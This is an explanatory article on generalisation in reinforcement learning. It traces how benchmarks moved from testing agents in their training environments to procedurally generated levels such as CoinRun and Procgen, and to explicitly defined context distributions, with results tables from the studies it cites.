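# Generalisation as a benchmark goal in reinforcement learning: procedurally generated levels and explicitly defined context distributions

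## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For a long time, researchers mostly tested these programs in the same environment they had trained them in. From about 2018, they increasingly used benchmarks in which a program trains on some versions of an environment and is tested on others, often algorithmically generated video game levels. These benchmarks are meant to measure generalisation, but the word covers several goals, and how useful a score is depends on which of them the benchmark was designed to test.

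### One game, one environment

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes a game called Maze, in which a mouse moves up, down, left or right and receives a reward when it reaches the only piece of cheese. The agent is the program that steers the mouse, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with (the walls, the cheese, the rules of movement). At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the maze, and chooses an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the agent learns by adjusting it. An episode is one run from the starting square until the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

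The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below one for every step before it arrives. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent does better by taking the shorter path.

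The standard mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the mouse got there. If the agent sees only part of the state, such as a small patch of cells around the mouse, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In both cases, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

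An agent that trains long enough in a single maze can collect the full reward with a memorised list of moves (up, up, left, up) that has no connection to where the walls are. If tested in the same maze, it would score the same as an agent whose policy responds to the walls. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that reinforcement learning research tends to "train on the test set". Keeping test examples separate from training examples had long been normal in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as captioned photographs.

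Testing an agent in its training environment is legitimate when it will only ever be used there, as with a controller for a single machine. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, call mastering one specific task the problem of optimisation, and observe that most research had concentrated on it. In an older sense of the word, an agent can also "generalise" within a single environment, as when a mouse starts in an unvisited corner of a familiar maze and has to cope with new states. Murphy separates this from generalisation across environments and considers both important. The benchmarks that spread after 2018 concern generalisation across environments, and describing it requires a mathematical object that contains many environments.

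### The contextual MDP

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced contextual MDPs in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with websites in mind. A visitor's response to a page depends on age, location, device and other things that stay the same throughout the visit. They called these things the context, and defined a contextual MDP as a function that assigns an MDP to every context, with all the MDPs sharing the same states and actions. They made no assumption about how often each context occurs, so an adversary could choose the context.

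Benchmarks need that missing piece, because without frequencies there is no average score to report. The version now in common use comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c))$$

Here $S'$ is the set of underlying states, $A$ the actions, $O$ the observations, $R$ the reward function and $T$ the transition function, while $\phi$ determines what the agent observes. The additions are $C$, the set of possible contexts, and $p(c)$, the context distribution. Each episode begins by drawing a context $c$ from $p(c)$ and then a starting state from $p(s' \mid c)$. The context stays fixed until the episode ends, because $T$ gives probability zero to any step that would change it. Fixing one context leaves a single ordinary environment $\mathcal{M}_c$, called an instance,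 such as one level of a game.

Formally, Kirk and colleagues follow Ghosh and colleagues in treating the context as a part of the state that never changes. Hallak and colleagues had considered this and rejected it because it produces one large model made of disconnected pieces, with no path from a state in one context to a state in another. For a benchmark, the two formulations describe the same collection of environments.

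The definition covers different kinds of context. In Maze, the context can be a random seed, a whole number that the level generator turns into a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells. $C$ is then the set of all seeds, and $p(c)$ gives each seed the same probability. If the maze stays fixed and a physics simulator moves the mouse, the context can instead be a pair of numbers, friction and gravity. With the pair (1, 1) the mouse stops where it should, but with (0.5, 1) it may slide past the turning. Changing the seed moves the walls and so changes the starting state, while changing friction or gravity changes the transition function. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, lists both wall placement and gravity as examples of context that the environment imposes on the agent.

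The seed and the pair of numbers play the same role in the formula, but a researcher can do more with the pair. A friction of 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so one can expect the mouse's behaviour at 0.6 to lie between its behaviour at those two values. Nobody can use seeds 41 and 43 to predict anything about the maze that seed 42 produces.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, divide context differently, separating the rules by which an environment responds to the agent from the layout in which those rules operate. A new maze changes only the layout, while new friction would presumably change the rules. Their experiments suggest that how well predictions carry over to a new layout depends on what the agent observes. They trained models to predict the result of each action in one room of a four-room grid, then tested them without further learning in the other rooms, where the rules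 of movement were the same. Models given the agent's position as coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates lay far outside those of the training room. Models given distances to nearby obstacles stayed much more accurate. Mesbah and Wu caution that distances are a favourable case, because they hardly change when a room moves.

The definition also doesn't specify whether the agent can observe the context. Biedenkapp shows why this matters with a small example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. An agent that sees the context earns the full reward every time. If the two contexts are equally likely, an agent that cannot see the context averages one half on its first move, however long it has trained. A disappointing average may therefore come from missing information rather than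 a flaw in the learning method.

### Training contexts and test contexts

To test generalisation, a researcher chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$ from $C$. Restricting the contextual MDP to either set means keeping the probabilities of the chosen contexts and rescaling them so that they sum to one. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return over contexts:

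$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

The inner term is the ordinary expected return in one instance, and the outer expectation averages it over the context distribution. Suppose a policy scores 10, 10 and 4 in three mazes. If the mazes are equally likely, its expected return is 8. If the third maze comes up half the time and the others a quarter each, its expected return is 7. The policy is the same in both cases, so readers need to know the context distribution to interpret a score.

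Kirk and colleagues then define the problem as producing a policy with the highest possible expected return on the test contexts, using only a limited amount of interaction with the training contexts. The test is zero-shot, so the agent gets no further training on the test instances. The Sonic benchmark of Nichol and colleagues was more lenient, letting an agent learn for a million time steps on each test level. In a zero-shot test, an agent with memory can still adjust within an episode. In Biedenkapp's example, such an agent could work out the context from its first reward and choose correctly from then on.

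There are practical reasons for such a strict rule. Kirk and colleagues point out that current methods often need too much experience, and make too many dangerous mistakes while learning, to be trained from scratch in the real world. Even a system that keeps learning after deployment has to perform reasonably well when first deployed. They add that a fixed policy is easier to audit, since every update would require new checks.

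### Three goals under one name

"Generalisation" can refer to three different relations between the training contexts and the test contexts.

**Average performance over the full training distribution.** The mouse gets a newly generated maze in every episode, and its score is the average over mazes from the same generator. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained one agent this way on a platform game with $2^{32}$ possible seeds. The agent encountered about two million different levels in training, none of which were test levels. Memorising particular levels therefore doesn't help, so Cobbe and colleagues accept the result as a reasonable proxy for generalisation. They prefer a fixed training set, though, because a setting that speeds up learning on unlimited levels does not necessarily help an agent learn more from a limited set.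 Kirk and colleagues take a similar view. They consider the protocol only a weak test of generalisation, but would still make it the default throughout reinforcement learning, in place of testing in the training environment.

In one sense, an agent generalises if it performs well on a whole distribution of contexts after training on a finite sample of it. The mouse might practise on a few hundred mazes and then face mazes from the full set of seeds. Its performance usually drops, even though the distribution has not changed. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that maximising return on a limited number of training contexts typically yields an overfitted policy, one that exploits peculiarities of the sample, even when those contexts come from the test distribution.

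Ghosh and colleagues argue that generalising is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map is the best policy during training. But if its map-reading works in only 80% of new zoos (a figure chosen for illustration), it would do better to look through the windows in those zoos, even though each map contains all the information needed.

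The same effect appeared in an experiment where an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess, and the picture stayed the same until it guessed correctly. A standard algorithm produced a policy that gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. A variant that worked through the labels by elimination performed equally well in training and better on new pictures.

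**Performance on a different distribution.** The mouse trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 and is then tested on a floor with friction 0.2, or it trains in a simulator and is then tested on real hardware. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies this case, in which the training and test distributions give positive probability to different sets of contexts. It then matters a great deal how far the test values are from the training values, and in what direction. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to behave correctly on values entirely unlike those it trained on, unless the designer builds in further assumptions or prior knowledge. Biedenkapp reports that learned policies still often fail outside their training distribution.

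Benchmarks built on generated levels pursue the first two goals, average performance over a distribution and learning that distribution from a sample. In the 2020 benchmark that includes Maze, Cobbe and colleagues use a separate protocol for each. For the first, they train and test on all levels and call what they measure sample efficiency. They use the word "generalization" only for the second, in which they train on a finite set of levels and test on all levels. Studies that control the context directly can report more than one kind of test. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 contexts for training, 20 others for testing within the training distribution and 20 for testing outside it, and reports a separate average for each set.

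### The generalisation gap

Alongside the test score, many papers report how much performance an agent loses between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues define this generalisation gap as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

The bar denotes restriction to a set of contexts. When the training and test contexts and their probabilities are identical, the gap is zero by definition, so the old practice of testing in the training environment could never reveal a gap. When the training contexts are a finite sample from the test distribution, the gap measures how much the agent's performance on the sample overstates its performance on the whole distribution.

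Suppose agent A has an average return of 9 on its training levels and 6 on the test levels, while agent B averages 5 on both. The gap between training and test return is 3 for A and 0 for B. Kirk and colleagues would generally compare test returns first, which favours A, but they allow that someone taking an agent into a new setting might prefer B because its training return was a better predictor of its later performance. That preference would be harder to defend if an agent that moved at random also averaged 5, since random moves also produce a gap of about zero.

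## How agents were found to memorise their test environments, 2009 to 2018

### A helicopter in unknown wind

The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition included a task in which a program had to hover a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point. The wind velocity changed from run to run, and the program did not know it in advance. Earlier helicopter controllers had learned from flights by a human expert, but the competition supplied no expert, so a program had to gather its own experience and risk crashing. Koppejan and Whiteson (2009), in *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Helicopter Control*, describe the fairly simple strategy that won. They worked with neuroevolution, which improves neural networks through repeated variation and selection.

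The organisers varied the wind on purpose. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) explain in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* that they redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. If the wind had stayed the same, a team could have tuned a controller to it beforehand and entered a program that learned nothing. In contextual MDP terms, the wind is the context. Because the organisers could set it directly, the task was a controllable environment, a decade before generated game levels became popular.

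Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) put the idea in general form in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*. They define a generalised domain as a set of decision problems together with the probability of each. These are the set of contexts and the context distribution of the previous section under different names. Hallak and colleagues introduced contextual MDPs six years later.

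The agent kept learning during these early tests, so they were not zero-shot. Its score included the reward it earned while learning. The tests therefore evaluated the learning algorithm, whereas most later benchmarks evaluate a finished policy.

### Evaluation overfitting

Two years later, the same four researchers developed the argument more fully in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011). They define evaluation overfitting as performing well in a test but not on the target distribution, the conditions that the test represents. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which the agent has to get a car to the top of a hill. Because researchers already know the best policy for this task, someone could enter a "learning algorithm" that starts with that policy and never changes it, and no program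 that really learns could do better.

Hardly anyone would deliberately build knowledge of the test environment into a program, but ordinary tuning does this to a lesser degree. A designer tries out learning rates, starting values and state representations, and keeps whatever scores best, so each trial adds some knowledge of that particular environment to the program. Whiteson and colleagues consider reinforcement learning especially exposed to this problem, because designers usually have the simulator and can run it as often as they like. When the score goes up, nobody can tell whether the algorithm improved or the designer just learned more about the environment.

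They count specialisation as overfitting only when it makes a program perform better on the test but worse on the target. A controller that works only for helicopters is fine if helicopters are the target.

Their remedy is to test on environments drawn from a distribution, and they describe three ways to do this. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they want, but the test uses new samples. In the secret version, designers get only a fixed set of practice environments. Secrecy guards against programs that exploit the distribution, which may only approximate the real target, but a trusted third party has to run the test and keep the distribution hidden. That is feasible for a competition but probably not for comparing algorithms over several years. The third version draws a whole distribution at random before drawing environments from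 it. It needs no secrecy, but it could require too many trials to be practical.

To show what such a test could reveal, Whiteson and colleagues used tile coding, a method that divides the range of each state variable into cells. A simple implementation has to know the range in advance, so they compared it with an adaptive version that works out the range as it runs. The environments were randomly altered variants of Mountain Car and two other standard tasks. They tried 3,024 settings of each version on 25 environments, then ran the best setting on 100 new ones. The adaptive version clearly beat a version that used one very wide range throughout, and roughly matched a version that was given the exact range for each environment. In a single environment, adapting would have brought no advantage, because a designer could have found the range by trial and error. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge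 that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive version, but the experiment is still a fair demonstration that testing on a single environment can miss a useful property of an algorithm.

They also noticed that average scores depend on arbitrary reward scales. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step but could just as well give −1,000, and rescaling the rewards in some environments can reverse a ranking based on averages. They suggested instead counting how often one algorithm beats the other in the same environment. When they pooled their three tasks, the setting with the highest average score did significantly worse on this count than the setting chosen by pairwise comparisons.

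Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) used adjustable problems for a different purpose, to find out which algorithm suits which problem. They compared Sarsa(λ), which learns the value of actions step by step, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, and found that each did better in some regions of the problem space. A single test problem would not have shown that the better algorithm depended on the problem.

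### Replaying action sequences in Atari games

The standard test of the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, which lets a program play a fixed collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. The games are varied and challenging for people, and commercial designers made them, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit an algorithm. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) is an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The games' reputation grew in 2015, when DQN reached human-level play in a large fraction of them.

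The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions nearly always led to the same result. A program could score well by finding a good sequence and repeating it without using any information from the screen. Some of these researchers had built a program called the Brute to do this. It stores the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

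Machado and colleagues proposed a small change called sticky actions. At each time step, the environment ignores the agent's new action $a_t$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25 and ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without the change. These are the average scores:

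| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Other researchers had already tried starting each game from a random position, but the game remained deterministic after the start, and programs like the Brute still did well. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, made sticky actions the default. Sticky actions typically lowered scores a little, but Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, still outscored DQN.

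Sticky actions dealt with blind repetition, but an agent that looks at the screen can also memorise. Testing it in the game it was trained on can't detect this, even with sticky actions.

### Mazes with random rewards

In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues thought a policy was unlikely to overfit to its training data because a simulator can always supply fresh data, but this reasoning fails if the agent trains on a limited number of levels and then has to play others. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested this case in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes where an agent had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. A random seed determined each maze, and the highest possible reward was always 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on separate mazes from the same generator.

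In the simplest type of maze, the best agents reached a reward of 2.1 in training regardless of how many mazes they trained on. Their test rewards averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

Network designs with the same training score could also differ on the test. The agents above used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture. Agents with fully connected networks also reached 2.1 in training, but after training on 1,000 mazes they scored 1.6 on the test, while the convolutional agents scored 2.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the convolutional design suiting the task, since an object in these mazes is worth the same wherever it stands.

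They then removed that regularity to see how much an agent could memorise. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of every object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object's appearance now gave no clue to its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 100 training mazes, the agents averaged a reward of 2.1 on those mazes. With 10,000, they averaged 1.2, still far above an untrained agent, whose expected reward was negative because of a penalty for running out of time. On the test mazes, they averaged −0.6 and −0.1 respectively.

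Sticky actions, which occasionally repeat the agent's previous move, didn't prevent memorisation. Even when Zhang and colleagues used them during training, alone or with random starting positions, agents could fit random rewards almost perfectly. Testing with sticky actions didn't reveal memorisation either. Agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 scored almost the same on their own training mazes with sticky actions, although their scores on new mazes were very different. A repeated move puts the agent one square off course, and an agent that sees the maze can step back and carry on with what it has memorised. The researchers recommend separate training and test sets even for environments that already contain randomness.

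The number of training levels an agent needs in order to generalise depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap between training and test performance after training on 20,000 mazes when the agent could see only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it.

### Alternative game modes and Sonic levels

Researchers could test agents on something new in Atari games without building another environment, because many cartridges came with several modes and difficulty settings. These changed things like the speed of objects or whether the player could see them. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default settings of four games, then tested it on other settings without further training. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of those settings.

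In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. One alternative mode looks the same as the default, but some cars speed up and slow down. An agent trained in the default mode scored 15.8 there, while one trained in that mode scored 29.9. In Space Invaders, an agent trained in the default mode scored 259 when the player's shields slid from side to side, while one trained with moving shields scored 754. Sticky actions were switched on in both games. In two of the three alternative Freeway modes, the score rose and then fell as training on the default mode continued, the usual sign of overfitting.

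Farebrother and colleagues combined two remedies from supervised learning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Together they raised the score from 15.8 to 20.6 in the Freeway mode with changing speeds, and from 0.2 to 5.8 in a mode with buses and faster, heavier traffic. An agent trained from scratch in the mode with buses scored 4.8, but simply repeating the single best action scored 5.0, so the regularised agent may have learned little more than to keep walking. In Breakout, the remedies lowered the score on the alternative mode from 43 to 31. They were more useful when the agent could continue training in the new mode.

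Nobody designed the modes to test algorithms, which is also the main attraction of the original games. But the 48 games with more than one setting have only 414 settings in total, fewer than nine per game on average. That is enough to show that an agent fails on a variation, but not to estimate its average performance over a large distribution or to find out how many variations it would have to train on.

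The Sonic benchmark from the same year had a similar limitation. Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and set aside 11 for testing. Most objects and textures in the test levels also appeared in the training levels, arranged differently.

Some learning transferred between levels. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 when it trained only on the test level and 3,128 when it first trained on the other 47 levels. Four people, with two hours of practice on the training levels and an hour on each test level, averaged 7,438. After about 50 million steps of training, PPO's further improvement on the training levels no longer helped on the test levels.

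Nichol and colleagues also included JERK, a simple program that does not use the screen as input. It tries action sequences, keeps a running average of the reward each one earns, and replays the best ones more and more often. It scored 1,904, more than PPO scored without prior training, even though the benchmark used a variant of sticky actions. The researchers attributed this to JERK's perfect memory and an exploration strategy designed for the game. Rainbow scored higher, at 2,749. In Sonic, a program could stay competitive by averaging over the randomness, although the Brute's collapse had suggested that a little randomness would make blind replay fail.

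In *Procedural Level Generation Improves Generality of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Justesen and colleagues got around the shortage of levels by generating them for several simple video games and adjusting the difficulty to the agent's progress. In some games, agents trained this way could play new levels from the same generator. Their performance on human-made levels depended heavily on the generator, and they could overfit to its style much as earlier agents had overfitted to a single level.

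### Varying the physics

Other researchers in 2018 varied physical properties instead of layouts, as the helicopter task had done. Their tasks mostly involved continuous control, in which an agent applies forces of any strength to, for example, a simulated robot. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents overfitted in these tasks too, but generalised once their training was varied enough.

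*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was the most systematic of these studies. It used six standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop, and defined three versions of each that differed in how two or three physical parameters were set. The hopping robot's joint friction, for example, was always 0.8 in the default version. In the random version, it took a new value between 0.5 and 1.1 for each episode, and in the extreme version it took values just outside that range, between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4. The other parameters varied in the same way.

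The researchers trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. They measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, rather than reward, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns a different reward for the same walk. "Default" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default version. "Interpolation" is the rate for agents trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" combines the three cases in which agents faced values outside their training range: trained on default and tested on random, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

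| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

The general-purpose algorithms A2C and PPO had nearly identical scores in the default test, but A2C was 15 points ahead in extrapolation. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. With the hopping robot, PPO's success rate fell from 85.5% in the default test to 39.7% in interpolation and 10.4% in extrapolation. A2C balanced the pole in every interpolation test and in 93.6% of extrapolation tests.

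The other two algorithms were meant to generalise better. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes that went worst, and RL² has a memory that should let it adapt to the physics it encounters. Packer and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose algorithms generalised better overall, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. RL² had trouble learning even the default tasks, and so did EPOpt combined with A2C, which succeeded in only 2.5% of default episodes. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about generalisation. EPOpt did learn when combined with PPO, and it improved on PPO alone in all three columns, though in only three of the six tasks individually.

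The size of the drops also needs careful interpretation. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle with the random version and fail on the extreme one. Lower scores were therefore expected. The differences between algorithms are more informative, since all of them faced the same ranges. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly concluded that picking algorithms by their training performance, the standard practice, leads to the wrong choice for generalisation.

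### Why named parameters did not become the standard

Tests with adjustable parameters existed well before the popular level generators. The helicopter competition took place in 2008, and the study by Packer and colleagues came out two months before Cobbe and colleagues presented their generated platform game, CoinRun, in December 2018. These papers contain some likely reasons why the earlier approach didn't catch on, though none was written to explain this.

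Testing on several environments seems to have been slow to catch on mainly because nobody supplied a ready-made benchmark. In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to identify suitable generalised domains, and called this a priority. In 2011, they observed that testing on several environments was still "not common practice", and again left specific benchmarks to future work. By 2018, Packer and colleagues found many studies that varied some property of an environment, but the results couldn't be compared because each study used its own tasks, variations and procedures. Atari, by contrast, offered dozens of games in one package, with published scores to beat.

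There was also an objection in principle, that whoever defines the parameters decides which variations are relevant and may unintentionally favour a particular method. Whiteson and colleagues had openly favoured one method in their demonstration. Farebrother and colleagues preferred Atari modes to parametrised environments partly because the modes are free of this bias. A level generator is open to the same objection, since someone has to write it, but the writer's choices are harder to see there than in a list of ranges for friction and mass.

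The kind of task may also have mattered. Packer and colleagues deliberately used control tasks without images, while the best-known successes of the decade came from agents that learned from screen images. In 2018, researchers had few ways to test such agents on thousands of variations of a task, and video games with generated levels provided one.

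## Procedurally generated levels become the standard test, 2018 to 2021

In December 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI presented CoinRun, a platform game in which every level is procedurally generated. The player starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right, while avoiding saws, pacing enemies and chasms. A year later, CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, the benchmark that much of the research on generalisation has used since.

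### From a seed to a level

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the same starting number, or seed, always gives the same sequence. A level generator uses that sequence to make each random choice in building a level, so the same seed always produces the same CoinRun level.

The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. Further random numbers determine the type of each section, the positions of the crates, and the position and type of each obstacle. In the Procgen version, they also determine the background and the artwork. The coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers later moved it, a trained agent ran past it.

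Other Procgen games build their layouts differently. Heist, in which the player steals a gem from behind coloured locks, uses Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every cell walled in and removes walls in random order, but leaves a wall standing if a path already connects the cells on either side. The resulting maze has exactly one route between any two cells. The generator then scatters locks and keys at random, with constraints meant to keep the gem reachable.

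The researcher chooses the seed and, in Procgen, an easy or hard setting for the whole game. In standard Procgen, researchers can't remove one saw from a level and keep the rest the same. C-Procgen, a later modification, gave them access to some of the generator's settings.

### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and on an unlimited supply. They used both the small network that DQN had used for Atari, which has three convolutional layers, and a 15-layer convolutional network called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions.

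| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks learned those levels almost perfectly but failed on a third of new ones. IMPALA had no advantage over the other network with 100 training levels, but it scored 17 points higher on the test with 4,000.

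The generalisation gap alone would be a poor measure of performance on new levels here. The small network, trained on 16,000 levels, had a gap of less than two points and solved 87.6% of new levels. IMPALA, trained on 2,000 levels, had a gap of seven points but solved 90.9% of new levels.

The number of training levels needed to generalise also depended on the game. In mazes where the agent saw only the cells around it, the gap between training and test performance was still 12 points with 16,000 training levels and fell to about one point with 64,000. In a harder variant of CoinRun, with coins scattered over a larger level, agents overfitted to training sets of up to around 4,000 levels.

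Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried to narrow the gap between training and test performance with methods from supervised learning. L2 regularisation helped, and dropout helped less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also raised test performance, as did covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. Combining L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and the coloured rectangles was only slightly better than using one of them, so the three may address much the same problem.

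Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these methods. The researchers either replaced some actions with random ones or strengthened the entropy bonus, a term in PPO's training objective that favours varied actions. Zhang and colleagues had found that sticky actions did not stop agents from memorising mazes. The two results are compatible because a method can raise test scores without fully preventing memorisation.

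### Sixteen games and one protocol

When OpenAI announced CoinRun's successor, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), it said that CoinRun, as a single game, probably didn't represent all the challenges an agent must face. The developers wanted the variety of the Atari collection, but with games that required generalisation.

CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper are platform games. In StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and CaveFlyer, the player shoots from a ship. In Maze, Heist, Chaser and Miner, the player finds a way through a maze or collects things in one. The other four are Leaper (crossing roads and rivers), Dodgeball, FruitBot (collecting fruit) and BigFish (eating smaller fish). All 16 games show the agent a 64 by 64 pixel image and accept the same 15 actions, so the same training program works for every game. They run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. The developers believe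 that more than 99% of levels are solvable.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend the following settings for measuring generalisation, with a separate agent for each game:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
| Approximate GPU time per game | 24 hours | 3 hours |

Procgen's designers chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalise at around that number, and because measuring performance on many training sets every time would take too much computation. Like Packer and colleagues with their parameter ranges, they picked a setting in which they expected agents to struggle. A generalisation gap on Procgen is therefore expected, and the benchmark is more useful for comparing agents than for showing that a gap exists.

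Returns in different games are on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues normalise them before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average return in a game, and $R_{\max}$ is the best achievable return or an estimate of it. For StarPilot and FruitBot, the estimate is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps. $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with the picture masked out, so it measures how much return an agent can get without seeing anything.

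In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. An agent that gets the coin in 80% of levels has an average return of 8 and a normalised return of 0.6. In the easy version of BigFish, where the constants are 1 and 40, a return of 8 is normalised to 0.18. The benchmark score is the mean over the 16 games. Multiplying all the rewards in a game by ten no longer changes the score, which removes one of Whiteson and colleagues' objections to averages. The two constants still affect how much each game contributes to the score.

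In CoinRun, an $R_{\min}$ of 5 means that a blind agent gets the coin in about half of all levels. Agents trained on 100 levels solved two thirds, which is not much better. The comparison is rough, because the first version of CoinRun was easier than the Procgen version in that it showed the player's speed on the screen.

### More levels, larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, using the hard setting. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

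In many games, the *training* score also rose once the set of training levels grew past a certain size. In supervised learning it usually falls, because more examples are harder to fit. The researchers argue that a large set of levels acts as an unplanned curriculum, in which what an agent learns on easy levels helps it with harder ones.

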